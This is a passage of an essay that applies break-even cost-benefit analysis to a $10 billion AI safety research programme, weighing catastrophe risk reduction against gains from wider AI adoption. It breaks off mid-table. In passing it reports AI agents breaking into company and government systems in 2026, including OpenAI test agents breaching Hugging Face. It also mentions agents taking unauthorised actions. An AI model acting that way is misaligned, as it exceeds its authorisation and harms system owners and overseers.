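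The break-even calculation largely withstands this objection because it applies the value of a statistical life only to small changes in risk, where economists have measured it. Dividing $10 billion among 330 million people gives about $30 each. At $10 million per statistical life, $30 is a fair price for reducing one's own chance of death by about 1 in 330,000, which is the 0.0003-point threshold in the table. Although the catastrophe is enormous, this change in each person's risk is smaller than the change from fitting an airbag. The total dollar value of the catastrophe is just shorthand for this calculation, and it becomes misleading when someone multiplies it by a risk reduction of several percentage points and reports the result as a benefit in dollars.

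Another objection is that adding up the values of individual lives may give too low a figure for extinction, in which everyone dies at once. A worker who accepts higher pay for a dangerous job expects their family to keep the money and their friends, colleagues and country to carry on. Wage data therefore can't measure what people would pay to protect all of these along with their own lives. A smaller consideration would lower the figure, because the value of a life may include what other people would pay to avoid grief, and nobody would be left to grieve after extinction.

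People also disagree about how to treat a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. A reduction of 1 in 330,000 in the risk of losing 330 million lives is worth 1,000 lives on average, so cost-benefit analysis treats it as equal to a safety measure that is certain to save 1,000 people. Readers who would prefer the certain 1,000 should demand a larger reduction before they fund the programme. Others think extinction is worse than the same number of deaths spread over time, and they should accept a smaller one. Neither view is an arithmetic error, and data on wages or airbags cannot show which is right.

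Extending the calculation to the whole world raises a further problem, because the value of a statistical life depends on income. Valuing eight billion lives at the American figure of $10 million each would lower the threshold to 1 in 8 million. At $1 million each, it would be 1 in 800,000. Using a lower value for people in poorer countries reflects what they can afford to pay for safety, but many people find it offensive to value those lives less. An analyst can avoid the issue by using one average for everyone and showing how the threshold changes with it.

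These disputes matter less for the $10 billion programme than their philosophical importance suggests. Suppose the critics are right and $10 million is a hundred times too high. Each life is then valued at $100,000, less than a tenth of the $1.1 million that LaTourrette and Willis treated as a lower bound. The loss from the death of every American is still $33 trillion, so the required reduction is 0.03 percentage points. If the baseline risk is 1%, the programme would need to remove 3% of it (author's own arithmetic). Jones argues similarly in an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business that, because life is so valuable, even a 1% risk justifies economically large measures. His argument still requires that the measures work, and a 3% reduction is too large to take for granted.

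### Leaving out future generations

All these figures count only people alive now, but extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. The value of a statistical life captures a little of this loss, to the extent that people pay for safety partly for the sake of children they have or plan to have, but it doesn't include the interests of people who would be born in 2200.

How much future births add to the loss depends mostly on the discount rate. About 3.6 million babies are born in the United States each year. If that continued indefinitely, all future births would count as about 103 million present lives at a discount rate of 3.5% a year. The required reduction would fall by roughly a quarter, from 0.0003 to 0.00023 percentage points. At a 1% rate, future births would count as 360 million lives, and the required reduction would fall by about half. At a rate of zero, the total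 keeps growing for as long as humanity would have lasted, and the required reduction approaches zero (author's own arithmetic).

Some philosophers would add nothing for people who would never be born, because they think an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and a person who never exists has not lost anything. Others hold that a good life has value whether or not the person was already going to exist, which makes the loss of the future the worst part of extinction. The choice between these views has little effect on a programme whose threshold is already 1 in 330,000, but it matters much more for the size of the budget. Klement on Investing reports that in Jones's model, the best level of spending rises from 15.3% of GDP to 29.5% when people care about their children and grandchildren. The choice also matters less for disasters that kill millions but leave humanity able to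 recover, because most future generations would still be born.

### Evidence on effectiveness

A required effectiveness of 10%, or even 1%, means little without an estimate of what research is likely to achieve. There are no past catastrophes to count, so an analyst has to estimate r from steps that are easier to judge.

Suppose the research has a 50% chance of producing a working technique, the leading developers then have a 50% chance of adopting it, and the technique has a 40% chance of still working on much more capable models. If it does still work, suppose it removes 20% of the risk. Multiplying the four numbers gives an r of 2%. With a baseline risk of 10%, that would be enough to break even if the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, but far too little if it would cost $1 trillion. The numbers are invented, but the exercise can help people who disagree about r find which step they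 disagree about. Someone may be optimistic about the science and still expect a low r because they think companies in a hurry will not use the results.

Two recent models, Gan's and the one in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, show catastrophe risk falling sharply when a company devotes more computing power to safety. But both take the productivity of safety research as an input. If the modeller assumes that a month of research lowers the risk by a certain amount, many months will lower it a great deal. Such models are useful for comparing research schedules. A government can't use them to find out whether research works, because any value of r taken from them depends on the productivity the modeller assumed.

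Surveys at least collect opinions from people who did not build the model. MIT FutureTech used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds and revise them after reading one another's reasons. According to IDM, the panel judged 18 of 24 categories of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. With cost-effective mitigations, it judged every risk to be lower; 13 of the 18 fell to 10% or below, while five stayed above, including dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. The 13 are weak evidence of a high r, because a fall from 11% to 9% counts the same as a fall from 30% to 9%. All 24 risks also stayed above 5%, so a risk that started at 12% cannot have fallen by more than 58% (author's own arithmetic). The mitigations were measures that society might take in general, and a research programme could be credited only with the ones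 it made possible.

A smaller RAND Delphi study, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), asked 24 American experts about 11 categories of law and policy that might get safety techniques into use. The experts were not strongly optimistic that any of them would make a catastrophe less likely. The study did not ask about safety research itself, but its results are relevant to adoption, because a technique that requires extra money or time from developers may go unused unless a law or an insurer mandates it. Twenty-four opinions are weak evidence, but they suggest a lower r than an assessment of the science alone would give.

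Researchers can measure model failures much more easily than the risk of catastrophe. They can count how often a model helps with a dangerous request, or how often an agent does something its operator did not authorise, and test whether a new technique reduces that number. Such reductions are valuable, but it would be a mistake to use them as r in the formula, because a technique that cuts harmful answers by 90% in a test does not necessarily cut the risk of catastrophe by 90%.

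Misuse by terrorists shows why. Casper told Harvard Gazette that developers who keep control of their models have good tools, including filters and user monitoring, which together make a model very secure against misuse, though not perfectly so. He expects a major attack to come instead through a closed model with poor safeguards, or through an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Suppose that well-guarded models account for 20% of the risk. A technique that halves the danger from those models removes 10% of the total, and less if would-be attackers switch to another model (author's own arithmetic). The same money might achieve more if spent on safeguards that are hard to remove from open-weight models, even if they did worse in early tests.

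Real incidents are a better guide than laboratory tests because they happen under the conditions that matter. In 2026, according to Harvard Gazette, AI agents built by OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic broke into hundreds of company and government computer systems. All four companies do safety research, which clearly has not been enough to prevent such failures, though there might have been more without it. If the programme led to fewer breaches per agent in use, that would be some evidence of a positive r. The evidence would be stronger for accidents like these breaches than for an engineered pandemic or a future system able to hide what it was doing.

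Automation could change the calculation for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. If AI systems could do much of this research themselves, $10 billion would buy far more experiments. But research is easiest to automate when a computer can score the result, and there is no such score for catastrophe risk. An agent that finds a better way to raise a test score shows that one kind of research can be done cheaply, but whether the method will be adopted and whether it will work on more capable models remain as uncertain as before. People would also have to check research produced by the kind of system whose reliability is in question.

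When the baseline risk of extinction is 10%, the required effectiveness is only 0.003%, so almost any useful research would seem to pass. The analyst doesn't need to know how large the effect is, but does need good reason to think that the research helps more than it hurts, because r can be negative. Research that makes models easier to control also makes them easier to sell, and could lead companies to deploy powerful systems sooner or to trust them too much. A programme with a 50.5% chance of lowering the risk by 1% and a 49.5% chance of raising it by 1% has an expected effectiveness of 0.01%, about three times the requirement (author's own arithmetic). If the two chances were reversed, the programme would do expected harm worth more than three times its cost.

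## Estimating the effect on AI adoption

The other half of the break-even condition is a × B, the extra benefit from AI use if the programme makes AI more trustworthy. If B is $5 trillion, a 0.2% rise in those benefits would cover the $10 billion cost, even if the research did not reduce the risk of catastrophe. A change that small looks easy to achieve, but ordinary surveys cannot detect it, so analysts have to estimate it indirectly. The net effect can be negative if extra use makes a catastrophe more likely.

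### From research to extra use

Kraprayoon makes the usual argument for this benefit, which is that only 32% of Americans trust AI, that their distrust will slow its uptake, and that research on reliability and security can help. The benefit depends on research making AI systems more reliable, or making their reliability easier to verify. Users and regulators then have to learn of the improvement and respond by using AI more or allowing more of it, and the additional use has to do more good than harm. If any of these steps fails completely, the adoption benefit disappears.

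The research may improve something customers never notice. Kraprayoon expects companies to fix failures that lose them business, such as a chatbot that gives bad customer service, and to neglect basic research on unexpected model behaviour. This neglect is a good reason to fund that research publicly, but it weakens the argument that the research would increase adoption, because few people choose a chatbot for the basic research behind it. Security may be an exception, since AI companies need it to sell to regulated industries.

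Buyers may also be unable to see real improvements. If they cannot tell a reliable system from one that merely looks reliable, they will not pay extra for reliability, and sellers then have little reason to provide it. Economists call this a market for lemons, after defective used cars. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) describes the same problem in AI and argues for independent certification, which already helps buyers in finance, healthcare and food safety. But *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that certifiers can be incompetent or too close to the companies they check. Its example is TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission charged TRUSTe with skipping more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised.

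Trust can rise without any gain in reliability. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) found in a randomised experiment that adding links and citations made people trust AI search results more, even when the links were wrong. News of real progress does not reliably raise trust. *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) randomly assigned 1,491 Americans to read about advances that did or did not involve AI. Readers trusted the AI advances less, though the gap was smallest in medicine.

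People's stated trust may also be a poor guide to their behavior. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) examines two signals that might persuade people to follow a computer's investment advice: a certificate, and a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification. Its title suggests that such proofs may leave stated trust unchanged but still affect how people invest, which is all that matters for a break-even analysis.

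People avoid AI for reasons other than distrust. The Next Web (2026) reports that 51% of American adults do not use chatbots, and that 60% of these non-users aren't interested. That leaves about 20% of adults who don't use chatbots for some other reason, which may or may not be distrust (author's calculation). Some workers avoid AI because they worry that relying on it will make them look less capable. Managers can also block tools that their staff would otherwise use. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) examined this possibility with 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain.

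Trust probably has more influence on what people let AI do than on whether they use it at all. In a study of 15 researchers, *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), 11 had to keep re-establishing their trust by checking the output, and participants limited their risk by giving AI low-stakes tasks. Similarly, 34% of Americans would let AI assist with hiring decisions, but fewer than one in ten would let it make the final decision, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. If research made some of the checking unnecessary, the benefits of AI could rise even if the number of users stayed the same.

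Senior executives say this kind of assurance would change their decisions. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* (September 2026), Vinh Nguyen, a former AI chief at the National Security Agency, reports on a year of meetings with leaders from Wall Street, government and technology. They wanted evidence that AI was controllable to reassure their boards, regulators and clients, and they thought it would remove barriers to deployment. These leaders were predicting their own behaviour and had reasons to ask for public help, but their statements concern the organisations whose decisions affect B most.

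People can use AI more without using it well. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) describes an experiment in which people made 20 decisions with AI advice, then 20 more with a piece of information that the AI lacked. The experimenters told them this. Showing them the AI's reasoning increased their trust in it, but they made less use of the information that only they had.

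Better information about quality can also raise the benefits of AI by reducing the use of bad systems. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people who used a poor AI lie detector without knowing its quality did worse than they would have alone, and their performance recovered once they learned how bad it was. An analyst who measures the adoption effect by counting users would record the reduced use of a bad system as a loss, even though people are better off.

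### Putting a figure on the benefits of AI use

Most forecasts of AI's economic value estimate its effect on productivity or GDP, which the analyst then has to convert into a ten-year total. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) that AI would raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, estimated far larger gains in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), calculating that current models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth over a decade. In its Economic Index report of January 2026, Anthropic lowered that figure to between 1.0 and 1.2 points to account for tasks on which Claude fails.

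The table converts these estimates into values of B (author's own arithmetic). The assumptions are that annual output would otherwise stay at $30 trillion, the gain builds up steadily over ten years, higher productivity raises output by the same proportion, and the discount rate is 3%.

| Estimate | Gain in output after ten years | B | Break-even adoption effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | 1.5% | $2 trillion | 0.5% |
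| Anthropic, 2026, lower figure | 10% | $14 trillion | 0.07% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 20% | $25 trillion | 0.04% |

The estimates differ more than tenfold, partly because they measure different things. Anthropic assumes that the whole economy adopts AI within the decade. If that would happen even without a trust programme, the programme could add very little, because hardly anyone would be left to persuade. An analyst therefore shouldn't take B from a forecast of universal adoption and then credit the programme with raising adoption. The $5 trillion in the running example would fit a forecast in which many useful applications are still missing after ten years.

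All three totals measure extra output, while B should measure net benefit, so the analyst has to subtract the cost of chips and electricity. GDP also leaves out much of what people gain from free chatbots. Jackson also counts the cost of accidents, which could in principle be large enough to make the net benefit of adoption negative. He cites a 2026 Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies already using AI had mature rules for governing autonomous agents. If B were negative, persuading people to use more AI of the same kind would make things worse.

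If the benefits grow steadily over the decade, about 70% of B arrives in the last five years, so a programme whose results appeared only after year five could still have most of its effect. If such a programme raised benefits by 0.3% from then on, its adoption effect over the whole decade would be 0.21% (author's arithmetic).

### Evidence on trust and use

American polls show that AI use can rise quickly while trust stays low. According to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, a Quinnipiac University poll in March 2026 found 51% of adults using AI for research, up from 37% a year earlier. The share who trusted AI-generated information most of the time or almost always barely changed, at 21%. The Rutgers survey found that 72% of adults had used a major AI tool by the summer of 2026, up from 50% in late 2024, while confidence in AI stayed at 46%. Pew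 Research Center (2026) also reports a large rise in chatbot use since 2024, alongside deep scepticism.

So people use AI without trusting it first, but the polls do not show that trust has no effect. AI improved over the same period, and 31% of employed adults told the Rutgers researchers that their job required them to use it. Use might have risen faster if people had trusted AI more.

Comparing AI use among people with and without concerns about it gives a rough idea of how much faster adoption would be without those concerns. Search Engine Journal's *Your Audience Uses AI But Doesn't Trust It* reports a YouGov survey, published in October 2026, in which 55% of Americans with at least one concern about AI used it weekly, against 61% of those with none. If concern caused the entire gap, removing every concern would raise weekly use by about a tenth. Concern may not explain the whole gap,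 because people who already like AI may both use it more and worry about it less. Also, the most common concern was data privacy, which much safety research does not address.

Suppose the programme nevertheless closed a twentieth of the gap, and that the extra use was worth half as much as average use, since the most valuable uses tend to come first. The adoption effect would then be about 0.25%. That is enough to break even if B is $5 trillion, but only half of what is required if B is $2 trillion (author's own arithmetic). The calculation leaves out any increase in what existing users let AI do, which could well be the larger effect.

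Two surveys of businesses suggest far larger effects. IBM surveyed 915 executives and found that companies investing in AI ethics reported 19% higher adoption. It also found that those spending more than 10% of their AI budgets on ethics made 30% more operating profit from AI than those spending 5% or less. If the investment caused the whole 19% difference in adoption, the gain would be worth $950 billion with B at $5 trillion, or 95 times the programme's cost (author's own arithmetic). But companies that can afford an ethics budget are probably better at AI in other ways too. Brian Goehring, who co-wrote the study, concedes that the spending reflects broader maturity in using AI. IBM also sells AI governance software.

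A survey of 2,699 decision-makers by the software company SAS, with research from IDC, has the same weaknesses. IT-Online reports that 59% of the insurers classed as leaders in trustworthy AI expected strong or high returns, compared with none of the laggards. These figures are only expectations, and the definition of a leader includes having good data, which would raise returns whether or not anyone trusted the system. A more useful finding is that nearly 80% of respondents, across industries, said their organisations overrode more than 10% of the decisions made by AI agents. The most common reason was that the agent had not explained its decision, and better research might help with that.

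### Nuclear accidents and the summer of 2026

Preventing a sudden collapse of trust in AI could matter more than raising trust gradually. Matheny, of RAND, told a congressional committee that a major AI accident in the United States could erase the country's lead in AI, much as nuclear accidents set back the acceptance of nuclear power. He did not estimate how large the setback would be.

Nuclear accidents have had mixed effects on adoption. American reactor orders were already collapsing before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, as costs rose and electricity demand slowed. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, but existing plants kept running, and American nuclear output roughly tripled between 1980 and 2000. The 2011 Fukushima accident had a much clearer effect. Japan had shut down every reactor by May 2012, and Germany permanently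 closed eight of its seventeen in 2011. Both countries lost output from working plants because their governments withdrew permission to run them.

An AI accident could lead to similar restrictions. Suppose there is a 5% chance over ten years of an accident that leads governments to impose restrictions eliminating a fifth of AI's benefits. The expected loss is 1% of B, or $50 billion. A programme that reduced the chance of such an accident by a fifth would have an adoption effect of 0.2%, just enough to break even (author's own arithmetic). The damage done by the accident itself is counted in L, so it is excluded here.

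An attack in July 2026 provided a partial test. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the attack received wide publicity. No survey shows a fall in use afterwards, and YouGov's October figures suggest that any fall was not dramatic. But YouGov's published results include no comparable figure from before the attack, and the Rutgers researchers interviewed people between 5 July and 1 August, so only part of that period came after it. In ITWeb's *Hugging Face incident charged up interest in agentic AI, say pros*, a regional head of the software company Cloudera says that nobody is walking away from open AI infrastructure and that organisations are taking the control of agents more seriously. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but his account is consistent with the polls.

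These incidents also differ from the accident that advocates of the programme worry about. The agents were taking a test, and most people who used a chatbot that month lost nothing. A failure that harmed thousands of customers could have a very different effect on adoption.

Ordinary polls are too small to detect an effect near the break-even value. A 0.2% relative fall in weekly use from 55% is a drop of 0.11 percentage points, and two polls would need about 3.2 million respondents each to detect it reliably (author's own arithmetic). Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) asserts that untrustworthy models scare away individual and institutional customers. The polls so far are evidence against a large effect of this kind, but they are easily consistent with one of 0.2%.

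### When more use brings more risk

So far the condition treats adoption as harmless. But wider use could give more people the chance to misuse AI, and make more hospitals and power grids depend on it. Let e be the percentage rise in catastrophe risk for each 1% rise in adoption, and suppose that benefits rise in proportion to use, so that a stands for both. The programme lowers the risk to p × (1 − r), and the extra adoption then multiplies what is left by (1 + e × a). The expected loss falls by:

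p × L − p × (1 − r) × (1 + e × a) × L = p × L × [r − e × a × (1 − r)]

The break-even condition becomes:

p × L × [r − e × a × (1 − r)] + a × B ≥ C

If r is close to zero, extra adoption is worthwhile only if B exceeds e × p × L. If B is $5 trillion, p is 10% and e is 1, extra adoption becomes a net cost once L exceeds $50 trillion. This limit applies whether the programme raises adoption by 0.1% or by 10%. The table shows what a 1% rise in adoption would be worth at different losses, before subtracting the programme's cost (author's own arithmetic).

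| Loss, L | e = 1 | e = 0.1 | e = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $49 billion | $49.9 billion | $50 billion |
| $10 trillion | $40 billion | $49 billion | $49.9 billion |
| $50 trillion | 0 | $45 billion | $49.5 billion |
| $3.3 quadrillion (death of every American) | −$3.25 trillion | −$280 billion | $17 billion |

A very large L therefore strengthens the case for reducing risk, but it can also turn the benefit of higher adoption into a net loss. With p at 10% and no adoption effect, the programme has to remove only 0.003% of the risk of every American's death to break even. If it also raises adoption by 0.2% and e is 1, the benefits of the extra use cover the $10 billion. But the research then has to remove about 0.2% of the risk to offset the added exposure, more than 60 times as much as before (author's own arithmetic). Advocates who use extinction to justify the spending therefore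 also have to subtract the added extinction risk from the adoption benefit.

They can reply that e is close to zero because catastrophe risk depends more on frontier development, which produces more capable models, than on how many people use existing ones. For example, another accountant using a chatbot does not make the next model harder to control. The attack on Hugging Face supports this view, since it began in a developer's own tests and did not depend on customer adoption. Gan separates the danger of using a model from the danger of moving to a more capable one, which allows for the same possibility.

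The reply is more convincing for loss of control than for misuse, because misuse requires access to a model. But customers pay for frontier development, so adoption can still raise the risk of loss of control. If 1% more use raised developers' revenue by 1%, their frontier spending by 0.5% and the risk by 0.1%, e would be 0.1. When L is the death of every American and p is 10%, extra adoption does net harm once e exceeds about 0.015 (author's own arithmetic), so "close to zero" has to mean below that. Nguyen, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, also argues that slowing the leading companies is no longer enough, because institutions are exploring open-weight models for high-stakes decisions.

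The value of e could be negative. If certification moved customers from careless developers to careful ones, total use could rise while the risk fell. Research that produces a method for comparing the safety of rival systems could have this effect, but research that makes every system more pleasant to use probably would not.

### The argument that safety measures increase harm

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) extend this worry in *AI Safety* by imagining a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk, which will improve her grip and help her climb higher but won't prevent her eventual fall. Giving her the chalk is a mistake, because falling from four feet would break a few bones, while falling from higher up could kill her.

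Their argument about AI has the same structure. They assume that AI will eventually fail seriously, that the world will be worse off the more powerful AI is when it first fails, and that safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful. If people also shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse, they shouldn't provide the safety measures. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle, not a policy recommendation. The reasoning seems sound but the conclusion is very implausible, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

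An optimist can argue that failure isn't certain if safety improves faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it can, because safety depends on fallible people and devices, and near-perfect safety requires precise control, while a powerful system can do enormous damage without any precision. An optimist can also reply that the damage could be limited when failure comes. People may also learn from failures, or gain enough from AI in the meantime to accept a worse failure later. Cappelen and colleagues similarly say that aircraft maintenance checklists may have contributed to larger planes and deadlier crashes, but that the benefits of mass air travel clearly outweigh that harm.

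In the running example, the weakest premise is that failure is certain, because p is 10% over ten years. However, a catastrophe that is certain in the long run could still have a 10% chance of happening this decade, and the analysis would count a programme that only delayed it beyond year ten as having prevented it.

The argument also has a version that needs no certainty. Suppose the programme removes a fraction r of the probability but lets AI become more powerful, so that the loss grows by a fraction g. Ignoring adoption, the expected loss falls only if:

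(1 − r) × (1 + g) < 1, which means g < r ÷ (1 − r)

If the programme cuts a 10% risk to 9% but the loss rises from $1 trillion to $1.2 trillion, the expected loss rises from $100 billion to $108 billion. The research does net harm if the loss grows by more than about 11%. If the research cut the risk by only 2% in relative terms, that limit would fall to about 2% (author's own arithmetic). Research that reduces risk only slightly is therefore the most vulnerable to the argument, especially if it mainly persuades people to rely on more powerful systems sooner.

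## Combining both benefits, and RAND's test of a national programme

The $10 billion programme would break even if it lowered the risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe by half a percentage point and raised the benefits of AI use by 0.1%, because each effect is worth $5 billion. An analyst who tested the two benefits separately would wrongly reject it, since neither covers the cost alone. Nobody knows either effect in advance, so the analyst needs to find every combination of the two that covers the cost. These combinations make up the break-even frontier.

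### Drawing the frontier

The break-even condition, solved for the absolute risk reduction, gives:

p × r = C ÷ L − (B ÷ L) × a

This equation gives a straight line when the adoption effect is on the horizontal axis and the risk reduction is on the vertical axis. The line runs from one percentage point on the vertical axis, where adoption contributes nothing, to 0.2% on the horizontal axis, where risk reduction contributes nothing. The slope, B ÷ L, is the rate at which one benefit can replace the other. Here it is 5, so a 0.1% rise in the benefits of AI use replaces half a percentage point of risk reduction.

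The table gives five points on the line. Its last two columns show the effectiveness, r, that the research would need to achieve each risk reduction at two levels of baseline risk (author's own arithmetic).

| Adoption effect, a | Value of the extra use | Risk reduction still required | Required r if p = 10% | Required r if p = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 point | 10% | 50% |
| 0.05% | $2.5 billion | 0.75 points | 7.5% | 37.5% |
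| 0.1% | $5 billion | 0.5 points | 5% | 25% |
| 0.15% | $7.5 billion | 0.25 points | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.2% | $10 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For people who think the baseline risk is only 2%, the top row is very demanding because research would have to halve the risk. With an adoption effect of 0.15%, research would have to cut it by only an eighth. The adoption benefit therefore matters most to people who think catastrophe is unlikely. The line is straight only because the example leaves out the possibility that wider use raises the risk, which would make each further increase in adoption worth less.

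### Points above and below the line

A programme above the line is worth more than it costs. For example, a programme that cut the risk by 0.6 points and raised the benefits of AI use by 0.1% would be worth $11 billion, $1 billion more than its cost. One that cut the risk by 0.4 points and raised the benefits by 0.08% would be worth $8 billion, so it would lie below the line.

The chart also shows the size of the surplus or shortfall. The first programme lies 0.1 points directly above the line, and 0.1% of $1 trillion is $1 billion. It also lies 0.02% to the right of the line, and 0.02% of $5 trillion is the same $1 billion (author's own arithmetic). A diagonal measurement would be meaningless because the two axes use different units.

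The line continues beyond both axes, where one of the effects is harmful. If the research led to safety checks so slow that the benefits of AI use fell by 0.1%, the programme would have to lower the risk by 1.5 points to break even. A programme that made AI more popular but raised the risk by 0.2 points would need an adoption effect of 0.24% (author's own arithmetic). Drawing only the part of the line between the axes assumes that neither effect can be negative.

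A programme's exact position on the chart is rarely known, but an analyst can draw a box covering the plausible range of each effect. If the whole box lies above the line, the programme is worth funding anywhere in the range, and if the whole box lies below, it is not. If the line crosses the box, the analyst needs better evidence about at least one of the effects. For example, a range of 0.2 to 0.8 points for risk reduction and 0.05% to 0.15% for adoption gives a box that the line cuts in half, with the programme worth $4.5 billion in the worst corner and $15.5 billion in the best (author's own arithmetic).

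Two programmes on the line have the same total value but may benefit different people. Extra AI use mainly helps the businesses and customers who use it, while a lower risk of catastrophe also helps people who never use AI. Jackson notes that even if AI is very beneficial overall, some people could receive the benefits while others bear the costs. The break-even condition adds up the dollars regardless of who gets them, so a government that cares about distribution has to consider it separately.

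### How the frontier moves

The table shows the effect of changing one of the three fixed values. The first row is the running example. The last column gives the risk reduction still required if the programme also has an adoption effect of 0.1% (author's own arithmetic).

| Assumption | Risk reduction required if a = 0 | Adoption effect required with no risk reduction | Risk reduction required if a = 0.1% |
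|---|---|---|---|
| C = $10 billion, L = $1 trillion, B = $5 trillion | 1 point | 0.2% | 0.5 points |
| L falls to $100 billion | 10 points | 0.2% | 5 points |
| L rises to $10 trillion | 0.1 points | 0.2% | 0.05 points |
| B falls to $2 trillion | 1 point | 0.5% | 0.8 points |
| B rises to $14 trillion | 1 point | 0.07% | None |
| C rises to $20 billion | 2 points | 0.4% | 1.5 points |

A change in L moves only the vertical end of the line, because L doesn't affect the value of a programme that leaves catastrophe risk unchanged. A change in B moves only the horizontal end. A higher cost moves the line outwards without changing its slope, so the programme has to do more to break even, but the exchange rate between the two benefits stays the same.

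The New Lines Institute's proposal for neuro-symbolic AI has a smaller C of $1.5 billion, so its break-even line runs from 0.15 points of risk reduction to an adoption effect of 0.03%. The institute argues that the most versatile forms of machine learning are still too unreliable for the most sensitive uses, so much of the benefit would presumably come from uses that are impractical today. If those uses made up 3% of B, the programme could break even by making them 1% more valuable (author's own arithmetic). The programme costs 15% as much as the $10 billion one and has to produce 15% as much benefit to break even, so its lower line doesn't make it a better investment.

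In practice L and B may change together. Jackson's scenarios assume that AI has large benefits and vary the damage from AI incidents. In a more dangerous future, a catastrophe might cost more, while frequent smaller incidents would reduce the net benefit of ordinary use. Suppose L doubles to $2 trillion and B halves to $2.5 trillion. The line now runs from 0.5 points of risk reduction to a 0.4% adoption effect, so a programme is easier to justify through risk reduction and harder to justify through adoption. The new line crosses the old one at an adoption effect of 0.13%. Programmes with a smaller adoption effect now have an easier requirement, and programmes with a larger one have a harder requirement (author's own arithmetic). Jackson argues that managing AI risk well matters more as the risk becomes more severe, and this example supports his argument for programmes that work mostly through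 safety.

If incidents became so costly that B was negative, the line would slope upwards. With B at −$1 trillion, a programme that raised adoption by 0.2% would have to cut the catastrophe risk by 1.2 points, compared with one point if it had no effect on adoption (author's own arithmetic).

### When the same research brings both benefits

The frontier shows the two effects as separate numbers, but the same research could produce both. Kraprayoon points out that attackers can manipulate advanced AI systems into unintended actions, and that the systems give convincing but false answers and behave in other ways that researchers struggle to predict or control. He argues that such flaws threaten public safety and hold back useful applications. Fixing one flaw could therefore move a programme upwards and to the right on the chart.

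If the analyst knows how the two effects are related, only one unknown remains. Matheny's comparison with nuclear accidents suggests one possible relationship. If a catastrophe also led governments to impose restrictions that eliminated a tenth of the benefits of AI use, each percentage point of risk reduction would protect 0.1% of those benefits. The programme would then break even at a risk reduction of 0.67 percentage points, with an adoption effect of 0.067%.

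The analyst could get the same answer by adding the lost benefits to the damage. A tenth of $5 trillion is $500 billion, which raises L to $1.5 trillion, and $10 billion divided by $1.5 trillion is again 0.67%. Either method is correct, but using both counts the restrictions twice and understates the requirement as 0.5 points (author's own arithmetic).

Whether the two effects are independent can also change the chance that the programme pays for itself, even when its position on the chart stays the same. Suppose the research has a 50% chance of lowering the risk by one point and a 50% chance of raising the benefits of AI use by 0.2%. The expected value is $10 billion, so the programme breaks even exactly. If the two outcomes are independent, there is a 25% chance of both and a 50% chance of only one, so the programme has a 75% chance of covering its cost. If both depend on the same breakthrough,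 that chance falls to 50%, though success would bring $20 billion (author's own arithmetic). The two cases are equally good under the break-even condition, but a minister who has to defend the spending afterwards might reasonably prefer the one with independent outcomes.

A programme above the line can also include work that isn't worth its cost. The next table divides the $10 billion among the three kinds of flaw that Kraprayoon describes. The effects are invented for illustration, and the last column uses the running example's values of L and B (author's own arithmetic).

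| Research area | Cost | Risk reduction | Adoption effect | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting manipulation | $4 billion | 0.3 points | 0.05% | $5.5 billion |
| Reducing false answers | $3 billion | 0 | 0.1% | $5 billion |
| Predicting and controlling behaviour | $3 billion | 0.2 points | 0 | $2 billion |
| Whole programme | $10 billion | 0.5 points | 0.15% | $12.5 billion |

The whole programme is worth $2.5 billion more than it costs, but the work on predicting and controlling behaviour costs $1 billion more than it is worth. Dropping that work would increase the programme's surplus, provided that the other areas don't depend on its results. But the work would be worth more than it costs if L, the cost of the catastrophe, were above $1.5 trillion. Someone worried about extinction would therefore keep it, although work on resisting manipulation lowers the risk slightly more for each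 dollar.

### RAND's $10 billion question

In October 2025, RAND considered what would justify the cost of preventing and responding to AI disasters. *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security*, a RAND study published in March 2026, applies break-even analysis to a single large research programme. Its subtitle describes the programme as a $10 billion bet on making the country's AI future more robust.

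According to Society Speaks (2026), a public discussion site, the study examines whether such an investment could be justified under various plausible assumptions about the risks, benefits and costs of AI. In the break-even condition, these correspond roughly to the expected loss (p × L), B and C. The emphasis on trustworthiness suggests that adoption, as well as catastrophe, matters to the case. This description gives only the study's question, so it is no evidence that the $10 billion would pay off.

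To test a programme under several sets of assumptions, an analyst draws a frontier for each set and checks the same point against every frontier. The following figures illustrate the method and are the author's own arithmetic, not RAND's. Suppose the programme would lower the risk by 0.5 points and raise the benefits of AI use by 0.1%, and the analyst tries a low and a high value for both L and B.

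| | B = $2 trillion | B = $14 trillion |
|---|---|---|
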